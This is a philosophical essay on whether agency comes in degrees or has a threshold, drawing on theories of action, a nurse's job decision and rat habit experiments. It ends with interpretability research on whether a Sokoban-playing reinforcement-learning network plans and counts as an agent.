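Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, sets a threshold for agency without mentioning reasons. An agent must have what she calls a two-way power, the power to do something or not to do it. Even a strong desire or a firm decision is not enough to produce a voluntary movement, because the animal still has to act. Nothing settles exactly how its body will move until the animal does so by acting.

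Steward requires only that an action have some description under which the agent could have refrained from it, so an animal need not be able to resist its instincts. A bored cat that spots a mouse in the grass may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but it can vary its route, its speed and where it crouches. A mother who cannot help jumping into a pond to save her child also meets the condition, since she could have jumped slightly differently. Davidson's condition has the same form, but it requires that the action be intentional under some description.

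By Steward's standard, the novice and the veteran are equally agents, and their presses are equally actions. The veteran may be unable to stay away from the lever, but it can presumably still settle when to press and which paw to use, whatever the food's value.

On Steward's threshold, if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, then no animal settles anything and there are no agents. Steward accepts this, but thinks it more plausible that determinism is false than that there are no agents. She argues that people have a deep tendency to see animals as sources of their own movement, and that this tendency, which appears in infants as young as three months, probably evolved because it tracks something real. This is some evidence that animals differ from stones, but much weaker evidence that their movements are undetermined. Steward acknowledges that people also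 see a circle on a computer screen as trying to reach another circle.

Indeterminism is also not enough for agency. O'Brien describes a computer with an 80% chance of suppressing one of its desire-like states and a 20% chance of acting on it. Its past does not fix what it does, but it is not clear that the computer itself controls the result. Steward treats openness only as a necessary condition and does not fully define action, so it is difficult to tell where among simpler animals her threshold falls. She places it at "a certain crucial level of complexity", which rats and cats surely reach.

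### Modelling outcomes, and Tomasello's four types

Davoody Beni considers the ability to make counterfactual models essential to agency. These models represent what would happen if the agent did one thing rather than another. He calls this ability "super-explanatory", meaning that it explains why agents share their other typical features. Agency is then a functional kind, defined by what a system can do rather than what it is made of, and his definition deliberately leaves room for artificial agents.

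Goal-directed control comes close to this ability, since the novice must represent what pressing would produce. But a rat could learn that pressing produces pellets without representing what would happen if it didn't press. Experimenters can test whether it represents both by also delivering pellets when the rat leaves the lever alone. A goal-directed rat then presses less, because pressing no longer affects whether it gets food. The veteran doesn't use a model of outcomes when it presses, but it can use one elsewhere, so it may still meet Davoody Beni's condition, which concerns an ability.

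This condition sets a threshold, but the ability it requires comes in degrees. One animal may model only the next few seconds, and another may compare several routes to food it buried months ago. The second is more of an agent if agency increases with the ability, but not if agency merely requires some of it. The answer matters less for rats than for bacteria, which seem to have no way of representing actions they are not taking.

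Michael Tomasello divides agency into steps. In *The Evolution of Agency*, from 2022, he describes four types, which he assigns to the ancestors of modern humans:

1. Goal-directed agents, the early vertebrates, pursued a goal and could go ahead or hold back. Lizards are his living model.
2. Intentional agents, the early mammals, could also compare possible plans before acting and inhibit an impulse. His model is the squirrel.
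3. Rational agents, the early great apes, could also monitor their own decisions and understand causes.
4. Socially normative agents, early humans, could also form goals together and hold one another to shared standards.

Tomasello's account also has a threshold below the first step. He does not count the worm *C. elegans* as an agent, because he thinks it moves and feeds without controlling its behaviour by comparing results with a goal. Each later type of agent keeps the earlier forms of control and adds a level that supervises them. This fits the additive view that Boyle rejects, and gives a fairly clear sense in which an ape has more agency than a lizard.

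But the steps classify kinds of animal, and both rats are mammals, so the novice and the veteran both belong to the second type. The evidence for the sequence is also indirect, because it uses living lizards and squirrels as stand-ins for extinct animals whose behaviour no one can observe. If some lizards turn out to compare plans, that step must have come earlier in their lineage or evolved more than once.

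### Gradual descent and differences in kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Gradualists sometimes argue on similar grounds that agency comes in degrees. People descend from creatures that were not agents, through a very long series of generations that each closely resembled their parents. Gradualists conclude that no agent could have had parents that were not agents at all, so agency must have grown by degrees.

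This is the argument by small steps again, with generations in place of movements. Small differences between parents and offspring are compatible with a vague threshold, or even a sharp one. Chimpanzees have 24 pairs of chromosomes and people have 23, because two chromosomes fused in one of our ancestors. Although the fused chromosome may have taken thousands of generations to spread, and its first carriers must have looked much like their parents, each animal either carried it or didn't.

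A new ability can also appear when small changes connect two old ones. Suppose an animal can learn that pressing a lever produces pellets, and can also learn to dislike pellets. If nothing connects these two things, it will keep pressing for food that it dislikes. A modest change in its descendants' brains could let their dislike of the pellets affect whether they press, which would give them goal-directed control that their ancestors lacked.

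Gradualists can answer that this connection might be stronger or weaker. Adams and Dickinson found only that rats pressed less for the devalued food, not that they stopped. Each press could have been partly goal-directed, depending somewhat on the food's value, or some presses could have been wholly goal-directed and others wholly habitual. The total number of presses fits both descriptions, and the same difficulty arose with the long-latency response in the arm.

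Evolution is a better argument against some thresholds than others. It is easy to imagine the ability to model outcomes beginning with a single action and a single kind of food, but harder to imagine such a small beginning for rationality as Boyle understands it, which changes perception, desire and action together. Boyle can reply that the change took many generations and that there is no fact about exactly when it was complete. He can also point to children, who learn to give and ask for reasons within their first few years, though nobody can name the day they became able to.

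## Whether a person who deliberates is more of an agent

Philosophers often treat choices made after deliberation as the fullest exercise of agency. Ferrero writes in *Action* that agency comes in various kinds and degrees. In the full-blooded kind, a person knows what she is doing and why, acts after explicit deliberation, and sees what she does as up to her.

Suppose a hospital in another city offers a nurse called Nadia a job running its children's ward. She has promised her brother that she will help look after their father, which is a reason not to move. She might accept the job in any of these ways:

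- After deliberation. She spends a week comparing the salary, the rents and her father's needs, and decides to accept.
- On impulse. She reads the offer after a bad shift and accepts within a minute.
- Out of compulsion. She thinks about it for a week and concludes that she should refuse, but she dreads disappointing people so much that she accepts.
- From settled character. She has arranged her life around the care of sick children for fifteen years. She accepts within a minute, and none of her friends is surprised.

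Nadia intentionally sends the same one-line email each time. By Davidson's criterion, all four acceptances are therefore actions, and none is more of an action than another. A gradualist who ranks the first above the others has to say what the first has more of. The difference can't just be deliberation, because Nadia deliberates for as long in the third case as in the first.

### Velleman's full-blooded action

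In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) compares two ways of catching a glass. In one, a child knocks the glass off a table, and a man's hand shoots out and catches it before he has fully realised that it is falling. In the other, an older child tells him to catch the glass and throws it, and he catches it on purpose. Both catches aim at saving the glass and take the same hand-eye coordination. Velleman argues that the reflexive catch lacks conscious control, and that adding this control turns mere behaviour into full-blooded action. He compares such an action to work in a company, where managers direct what the workers do.

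According to Velleman, a deliberate catch comes about like this:

1. The man wants to save the glass. He also has a standing inclination to be in conscious control of what he does.
2. This inclination holds him back until he accepts that he is going to reach for the glass.
3. Once he accepts this, the same inclination pushes him to reach, because doing what he has accepted he will do puts him in conscious control.
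4. He reaches for the glass because he already knows that he is going to.

In the reflexive catch the order is reversed. His hand moves, and he finds out what he is doing by observing it.

Velleman writes that people exercise agency only partially or imperfectly in marginal cases, and that a capacity fully reveals its nature only when someone fully exercises it. He therefore doesn't look for the minimum that agency requires. This suggests that agency comes in degrees, up to a maximum. But his explanation seems to put a threshold just below that maximum, since a man either knows that he will reach for something before he does so or finds out afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reports Paul Katsafanas's objection that self-knowledge comes in degrees and that Velleman has no way to compare them. For example, Nadia may know that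 she is accepting the job without knowing that she is doing it mainly to impress her sister.

Conscious control also takes much less than a week of deliberation. Velleman says people exercise it through practical reasoning, but the man's reasoning has only three short steps: he wants to save the glass, he could save it by reaching out, and so he will. When Nadia accepts on impulse, she has a whole minute, and she knows what she is going to type before she types it. Her acceptance could therefore be as full-blooded as one that took her a week.

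Velleman would probably rank the compulsive acceptance lower. As Jennifer Hornsby explains in *Agency and Alienation*, he thinks that an addict who injects heroin against her better judgment falls short of full agency, as does someone who acts half-heartedly because she is depressed or tired. Hornsby rejects the view behind this ranking, on which beliefs and desires cause bodily movements and philosophers must add something further to account for the agent. She would start instead with a human being who exercises her capacity to do things, so that nothing needs to be added. If Hornsby is right, the addict may lack self-control without being any less the agent of the injection.

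### Bratman's imagined creatures

Bratman (2000), in *Valuing and the Will*, studies human agency by imagining a simple creature and giving it one new capacity after another. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he traces this method of "creature construction" to a 1974 article by Paul Grice. In a passage included in *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)*, Grice explains that a philosopher works out a psychology for each type of creature, compares it with the concepts that people apply to real creatures, and reworks it if the two don't match.

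Bratman's series goes roughly like this:

1. A creature acts on whatever it wants most at the moment, given what it believes.
2. A creature can also reflect on its desires, and they may change as a result.
3. A creature can also make plans. Once it has adopted a plan, it keeps to it unless it has some special reason to reconsider, and it fits its other choices around the plan.
4. A creature can also adopt policies about its own desires, such as a policy of giving a certain desire no weight when it decides.

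*Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) illustrates the last step with a hiring committee that decides in advance to give great weight to a candidate's field and ignore rank. Nadia could similarly have a policy of ignoring her fear of disappointing people. On Bratman's account, a desire is truly hers if she has a policy of treating it as a reason and that policy does not conflict with her other policies.

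By this standard, the acceptance from settled character does very well, because it follows from policies Nadia has held for years. The compulsive acceptance does badly, because it results from a fear she means to ignore. As Millgram notes, a policy can also guide her when she isn't conscious of it, so Velleman and Bratman can disagree about how to rank a choice someone makes without thinking.

Like Tomasello's four types of agent, these creatures seem to form a scale. Bratman doesn't treat any of the steps as the threshold for being an agent at all, though someone could, perhaps choosing planning. Millgram points out that Bratman offers one model of a self-governing agent and leaves open whether there are others. The order of the steps is also partly the builder's choice. A creature given the ability to cooperate before the ability to plan would be sociable but live in the present, and it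 is not clear that a solitary planner would be more of an agent. We can't use the series to rank Nadia's four acceptances, because she has all of these capacities each time.

Bratman also treats deliberation and planning as separate stages. A person deliberates about what to do, ends the deliberation by forming an intention, and then works out the means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes this using reinforcement learning, a theory of how creatures learn from the difference between expected and actual outcomes. Ordinary decisions give the criticism some support. Nadia might start planning the move before she has decided on it, and discover from looking at flats that she doesn't want to go. If the stages overlap like this, her deliberation may not end at a definite point.

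### The regress of deliberation

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012), argue that people must be able to act for reasons without deliberating first. Applied to Nadia, their argument goes like this:

1. Deliberating is something that Nadia does, and she does it for a reason. She sits down to make a list of pros and cons because the decision matters to her.
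2. Suppose that nobody can act for a reason without first deliberating about whether to do so.
3. Then Nadia must have deliberated about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about deliberating, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete such a series, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation is a tool for improving an ability people already have, the ability to respond to reasons. Nadia uses this ability even while she deliberates. When her father comes to mind and she puts him on the list, she responds to a reason without first deliberating about whether to.

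Someone could try to stop the regress by denying that deliberating is an action. Velleman similarly calls conscious control an activity, something people do, but not a full-blooded action, because if it were one, they would have to control their controlling. The denial is less plausible for deliberation, since Nadia can schedule hers for Sunday or abandon it halfway.

The regress rules out deliberation as a threshold for acting for reasons, but deliberated acts could still rank higher. If deliberation is a tool for responding to reasons, though, it helps only when it makes a person respond to them better. Making a list might remind Nadia of her promise, or it might be a way to put off talking to her brother. Millgram gives the example of a writer who procrastinates by insisting on sharpening his pencils, making coffee and reading all the relevant literature before he starts.

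### Experts who act without deliberating

Skilled people often deliberate less than beginners do. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires. The commanders had usually recognised a familiar type of situation and taken the first course of action that seemed workable, rarely comparing options. If deliberating made a person more of an agent, a trainee who had to stop and compare three plans would be more of an agent than a commander who saw at once what to do.

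Attending to one's own movements can even make skilled performance worse. Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) had people dribble a football through a line of cones. Experienced players, using their better foot, did this faster while listening for a particular word than while attending to which side of the foot had touched the ball. Novices did better when they attended to their feet.

The philosopher Barbara Montero replies in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts think about what they are doing far more than such studies suggest, and often perform better for it. Even if she is right, thinking about an action while doing it isn't the same as weighing whether to do it. Velleman can also accept the studies' findings. In a footnote, he allows that a catcher may leave the details of a catch to the reflexes that make up his skill, as long as he consciously controls whether he makes the catch.

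Defenders of deliberation could say that experts deliberated during training and that their present actions inherit the value of that deliberation. Nadia's settled character may similarly have come from choices she once thought hard about, but she may instead have grown up in a family that looked after sick children and never have asked herself whether to care about them. It would be odd to say that this made her acceptance less her own.

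A gradualist can avoid these problems by measuring agency by responsiveness to reasons. The fire commander then ranks high because he notices more of what matters and acts on it. Deliberation raises a person's rank in some cases and lowers it in others. It would lower the commander's rank if he stopped to compare plans while the roof was giving way.

### Millgram's objection to an ideal

In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) objects to ranking agents by how closely they approach an ideal. He thinks the central feature of agency is the ability to stay on course despite disturbances, which he calls determination. If he kicks a ball across a car park towards his car, a gust of wind may blow it off course, but if he walks there himself, he will correct for the wind and go around any children in the way. Agents can also resist reasons to give up. A friend of his keeps one day a week free for rest,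 even though she has a convincing reason to do each task on her list that day.

Staying on course takes different abilities in different circumstances. Someone driven only by goals won't know what to do when those goals stop making sense, like a social climber at court after a revolution abolishes the nobility. A planner does well in a stable society but badly if she is so poor that every small unexpected expense upsets her plans. Creatures that do more of whatever feels good can find new goals when the old ones stop making sense, but they are vulnerable to addiction.

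To stay on course everywhere, an ideal agent would have to change its design to suit each new environment. Millgram argues that we don't understand what this would mean. A goal-driven agent cares about its mission because of its goals. If it becomes an agent of another kind, it loses the goals that made it care, and it is unclear in what sense it is still pursuing the same mission. If the ideal isn't coherent, we can't measure how far anyone falls short of it.

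This is a good objection to treating Nadia's week of deliberation as closest to perfect agency. Taking a week serves her well if the offer stays open, but if the hospital wants an answer by noon, only the quicker versions of Nadia get the job. But the objection doesn't rule out every scale. We can compare people's heights without an idea of the tallest possible person, and we could compare agents by how many kinds of disturbance they can withstand. We would have to decide which environments to count, though, and each of two agents might do better than the other in some of them. Millgram's argument therefore fits the view that agency has several dimensions better than the view that it has a single scale.

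### Degrees of responsibility

People readily say that someone was only partly responsible for what she did. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible only if she can recognise reasons and act on them, and they concentrate on the minimum that this requires. D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson extend their account in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility* (2013). They argue that a person is more or less responsible depending on how well she can do each of these things:

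- Recognising reasons. What matters here is how far the pattern of reasons that a person recognises makes sense. If Nadia could see that a stroke would be a reason to stay with her father but not that a heart attack would be, her pattern would have a strange gap in it.
- Reacting to reasons. We imagine situations in which Nadia has sufficient reason to refuse the job and does refuse it. The more closely such a situation resembles the actual one, the more reactive she is. After deliberating, she might have refused if her father had been slightly more ill. Under compulsion, she might have refused only if leaving would have killed him.

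Dana Nelkin argues in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016) that even a fine-grained measure of this kind is incomplete, because blame and praise also depend on how hard it is to do the right thing, in effort or sacrifice. Suppose two nurses would have refused the job in exactly the same circumstances, but one would have had to fight off a panic attack to refuse. If both accepted the job and so broke a promise, we should probably blame that nurse less, although the two are equally responsive to reasons.

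The table applies these standards to Nadia's four acceptances. Some entries depend on details that the example leaves open.

| How she accepts | Weighed beforehand | Conscious control (Velleman) | Fits her policies (Bratman) | Would have reacted to a good reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After deliberation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Readily |
| On impulse | No | Probably | Unclear | Perhaps |
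| Out of compulsion | Yes | Doubtful | No | Hardly |
| From settled character | No | Probably | Yes | Probably |

*Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control* (Hu 2020) links responsibility directly to agency. It identifies free agency with the ability to respond to reasons, and places exercises of agency on a continuum from basic voluntary control to actions that merit moral evaluation. If this is right, degrees of responsiveness are also degrees of free agency. But blame is a poor guide to how much agency someone has. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint responds very well to his reasons, and nobody blames him. Similarly, in Nelkin's cases, the nurse who finds it harder to refuse does not obviously do any less when she accepts.

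### Rawls's circle

A threshold theorist can accept all of these measurements and still deny that anyone is more of an agent than anyone else. The best way to do this is to borrow the idea of a range property from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). All the points within a certain range have such a property equally, although their positions differ. Rawls's example is being inside a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, a point at the centre and a point 0.99 from it are equally inside, while a point 1.01 from the centre is outside.

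Rawls uses this idea to explain how people can be equals when their abilities vary. Some people have a better-developed sense of justice than others, but anyone who has the capacity to the required minimum is owed the full protection of justice. A threshold theorist can similarly say that creatures differ in self-knowledge, planning and responsiveness to reasons, but that all those who meet the minimum are equally agents.

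The geometry alone can't show that this is the right way to think about agency. Distance from the centre is also a real property of each point, and critics of Rawls such as Richard Arneson have asked why only the boundary should matter. Ian Carter answers in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) that respecting people involves refusing to grade their abilities once they meet the minimum. This is a moral reason to ignore the differences, and it applies only to questions about this kind of respect.

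It does apply to who may decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a person to be able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a decision. The Act doesn't require long deliberation, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks these abilities. Nadia's impulsive acceptance therefore counts as much as her considered one. Ferrero similarly holds that only full-blooded agents can fully bear rights and duties. If the features that make someone a full-blooded agent come in degrees, equal rights need a range property of some kind.

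For other purposes, treating agents as equal leaves out what people need to know. Nadia's brother wants to know how angry to be about the broken promise, the hospital wants to know whether she is likely to change her mind, and a therapist would want to know whether she could have said no. They all need to know how she came to accept, not just that she is an agent.

Rawls's circle also applies to persons rather than acts, so it can't distinguish the four acceptances if Nadia has the same capacity to act in all of them. Compulsion may be an exception. If Nadia can never bring herself to refuse anyone, she can recognise reasons to refuse but never act on them, so she has less of this capacity than someone who answered one email too quickly.

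## Whether a game-playing program that learned to plan is an agent

A neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban plans its moves, although nobody built a planner into it. This differs both from a rat pressing a lever out of habit and from Nadia spending a week weighing a job offer. Researchers have located the network's plans and found that altering them changes its moves, so they know more about how it chooses than anyone knows about how a rat does.

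### Stored values and models of outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas compares this to a newcomer to London learning her way around with a map and some trial and error.

One simple method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the program takes that action there and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each action the program corrects the entry:

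Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for any action in the new situation s′. The number γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.

Other programs use a model, which represents what each action is likely to lead to. They compute the expected value of an action by multiplying the probability of each outcome o by its value and adding up the results:

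expected value of a = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Suppose a program can turn left for a reward of 10 or right for a reward of 2, and the run then ends. After enough training, either kind of program turns left. The designer then changes the reward on the left to −5. A program with a model, once it has the new value, compares −5 with 2 and turns right immediately. The Q-learning program still has 10 in its table. If α is 0.1, the first left turn after the change lowers the entry only to 10 + 0.1 × (−5 − 10) = 8.5, and it takes eight left turns in total to bring the entry below 2.

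Psychologists test for the same difference when they make a rat's food repulsive. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* notes that a standard textbook compares learning with a model to goal-directed behaviour, and "model-free" learning, such as Q-learning, to habit.

### Butlin on goals and reasons

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the correct answer, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". Both kinds of system learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the effects of those outputs. It strengthens a move in a game because of the reward that followed,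 whereas supervised learning strengthens the answer "cat" because it matches the label, whatever happens next.

Even the Q-learning program meets this threshold. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Butlin argues that systems that use a model to search through possible outcomes can do something more, which we can reasonably call acting for reasons. The case for this is much like Heyes and Dickinson's case for the rat. The program turns right because of what each turn leads to and what each result is worth, and if either changed in its model, its choice could change too.

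This may make acting for reasons too easy. A satnav represents where each road leads, estimates how long each route would take and selects the fastest, but we would normally say that the driver, not the satnav, has a reason to take the ring road. Butlin could exclude the satnav because it did not learn its goal from rewards. But a programmer could write a few dozen lines of code that learn the probabilities and values of two outcomes and multiply each outcome's probability by its value, and it seems strange to say that this program has reasons.

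Defenders of Butlin can accept that the program is an agent, but a very limited one. On Hurley's account, it might have one small island of practical rationality. Critics then have to say whether the program lacks something agency requires, such as the ability to question a desire, which Korsgaard emphasizes, or has everything required but only to a very small degree. The second answer fits a gradualist view at least as well as a threshold view.

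### Finding plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid and must get each onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It rivalled programs with built-in planners, and solved more levels when it was made to wait before its first move. This suggested that it was planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might have produced the same results.

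Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this type. By their definition, a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They investigated each part:

1. They trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read the network's internal activity at each square. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's arrival. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had already worked out much of this information.
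2. They watched the decoded plans develop. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network replaced some routes that turned out to be blocked. When it had to wait for five steps, its plans became more accurate.
3. They changed the plans. In 200 levels the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and in another 200 a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The researchers added the internal pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one.

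The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, for each layer the researchers altered. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes.

| Plan altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, control | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, control | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

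Bush and colleagues designed these levels themselves, and most were easy. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used difficult standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Altering a box's planned direction at a single step produced the intended change about half the time, and 82.5% of the time if they counted success with any of the three alternative directions.

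The researchers also noticed that the network sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Its plans improve about 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they made the network wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Circling therefore seems to give the network time to plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and 59 of them store planned movements. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The connections between channels encode where a move in each direction leads, so the network has learned part of a model that nobody gave it.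 Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. This counts against the 2024 paper's tentative conclusion that the network does not choose between alternative plans.

Other researchers have applied the same probes in other studies. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that Sokoban networks with fewer layers compensated by continuing to plan from one step to the next. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned, without showing them the 2025 results. The teams rediscovered 75.8% of the main findings on average, but they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

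### Neither habit nor deliberation

The network solves boards it has never encountered by working out where the boxes could go. It cannot have learned a response to these boards. It also adapts its plans when walls appear or disappear during a level. Both abilities count against the textbook comparison, which would group the network with habits because it learned without a built-in model.

Even so, the network would fail the test that the novice rat passes. Its only input is the board, and its connections don't change after training, so it would go on filling targets even if the designers started deducting 10 points for each one filled. It responds to changes in what its moves would lead to, but not to changes in what the results are worth, and goal-directed control requires both.

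The network doesn't deliberate either. Nadia weighs a salary against a promise, and can ask whether she wants a new job at all. The network compares routes, but it cannot consider whether to solve the level. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, its plans don't represent any disadvantage to a longer route. It usually takes the shorter one because a chain of planned pushes connects sooner when it has fewer squares to cover. Similarly, a woman who goes to the nearer of two shops only because she thought of it first has not weighed the distances.

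The network partly resembles Bratman's planning creatures, which fit their choices around plans they have already made. When two boxes must cross the same square at different times, some channels store the later push until the earlier one is over.

A network can also have both planning and something like habit. Cruz (2025, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*) found that a chess network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes learned preferences that override look-ahead in a chess network. So finding a plan inside a system doesn't show that the plan determines what the system does, which is why the experiments that altered the Sokoban plans are important.

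Threshold theorists disagree about this case. The Sokoban network seems to model outcomes as Davoody Beni requires, because it represents pushes along routes it then abandons. It fails Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions because it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Fulda would add that its goals belong to its designers. The network's lack of a penalty for distance complicates this a little, because its learned values therefore differ from the rewards its designers chose. But that difference doesn't give the network a goal of its own, any more than a faulty thermostat has one because it keeps a room at 19 degrees when set to 20.

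Training also produces a real series of small steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. Copies with more accurate plans tended to benefit more from waiting, and waiting reliably helped only once the plans were fairly well formed. A gradualist can say that the network gained agency little by little. A threshold theorist can say that it became an agent when its plans began to make waiting helpful, while accepting that no copy was clearly the first agent.

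### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to detect agency from behaviour alone. They start from Daniel Dennett's idea that we predict a falling stone best by physics, but predict an animal best by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A "device" explanation gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does what serves it best. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

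P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device explanations, the triangle could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while under the agent explanations it was heading for one of the balloons. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, so the method classified it as an agent.

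The resulting probability measures our confidence that the program is an agent, not its degree of agency. Suppose that a program's behaviour in one run is 4 times as probable if it is an agent as if it is a device. The probability that it is an agent is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If four more independent runs each give the same ratio, the combined ratio is 4⁵ = 1,024, and the probability rises to 1,024/1,025, which is above 0.999, even though the program has not changed.

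In one of Orseau and colleagues' trials, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. This path was about 98,000 times as probable on the agent explanation as on the device explanation. The ratio was far lower for the direct path to the magenta balloon. If the ratio measured agency, the triangle would have shown more agency when it took the less efficient route.

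A gradualist could use the average ratio per run instead, which stays at 4 however many runs we observe. But this ratio depends only on how well each explanation fits the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues point out that there can be strong reason to explain even a purely reactive system as an agent. Their example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead, because saying "it wants to win" is much simpler than describing all its connections. A vast lookup table that made exactly the same moves as the Sokoban network would get the same score, although it would contain no plans.

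### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at mechanisms instead, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems have no memory. Their output depends on the present input, as in simple reflexes.
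- Class II systems have a memory, but the rule by which they use it is fixed. An example is the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before.
- Class III systems change their own rule in response to what they have done. If T is the rule, I the input and R the output, then R at time t is T_t(I_t), apart from random error, and the next rule, T_{t+1}, depends on both T_t and R_t.

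Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. One of their Class III examples is a memristor that gradually adjusts its own sensitivity. The classes are not degrees of agency under this proposal, since Class II systems have no more agency than Class I systems.

The classes are hard to apply. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" just means switching fully on or off. They could defend the distinction by saying that some bang-bang thermostats switch on at one temperature and off at a higher one, so they must retain their current state between those temperatures.

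The Sokoban network poses a bigger problem. It is a recurrent network, a type that Kagan and colleagues put in Class III. But they put the ordinary memristor in Class II because its state changes while the rule that governs it does not, and the same is true of the Sokoban network after training. By that reasoning, the network was in Class III while it was learning and dropped to Class II when it stopped, so it could have been an agent only before it had finished learning to play. Kagan and colleagues could avoid this by counting the network's changing activity as part of its rule, but then they would need to explain why the memristor's changing resistance is not part of its rule too.

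### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like this one are unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions into four, and claim that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of them:

- Boundary. When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the agent or part of its surroundings. We can likewise draw the boundary of a program around a whole network or only its last few layers.
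- Source of action. Whether a system causes its own behaviour depends on which variables we include in our account of the causes.
- Goal. Every behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- Adaptation. A program that follows a fixed rule makes different moves in different situations, so it adapts if any change in output counts. If only a change in the rule counts, it does not.

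Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. Since agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that a thermostat can be an agent in one frame and not in another. The answer within each frame can still be yes or no, so this isn't gradualism. Whether something is an agent depends on the frame, much as whether someone is tall depends on the comparison class.

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on a frame, it belongs to a perspective and not to the system itself. But something can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both facts hold whatever anyone thinks. However, physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues leave open even how to choose a frame.

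Some of the choices are only about what a word means. After training, the Sokoban network's moves vary with the board, but its connections no longer change. Observers who disagree about whether it is "adaptive" can accept both facts and need only say which kind of change they mean.

The argument about boundaries is stronger for programs than for living things. A bacterium's membrane gives it a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer, but nothing comparable separates the Sokoban network from the computer that runs it or the program that draws the board.

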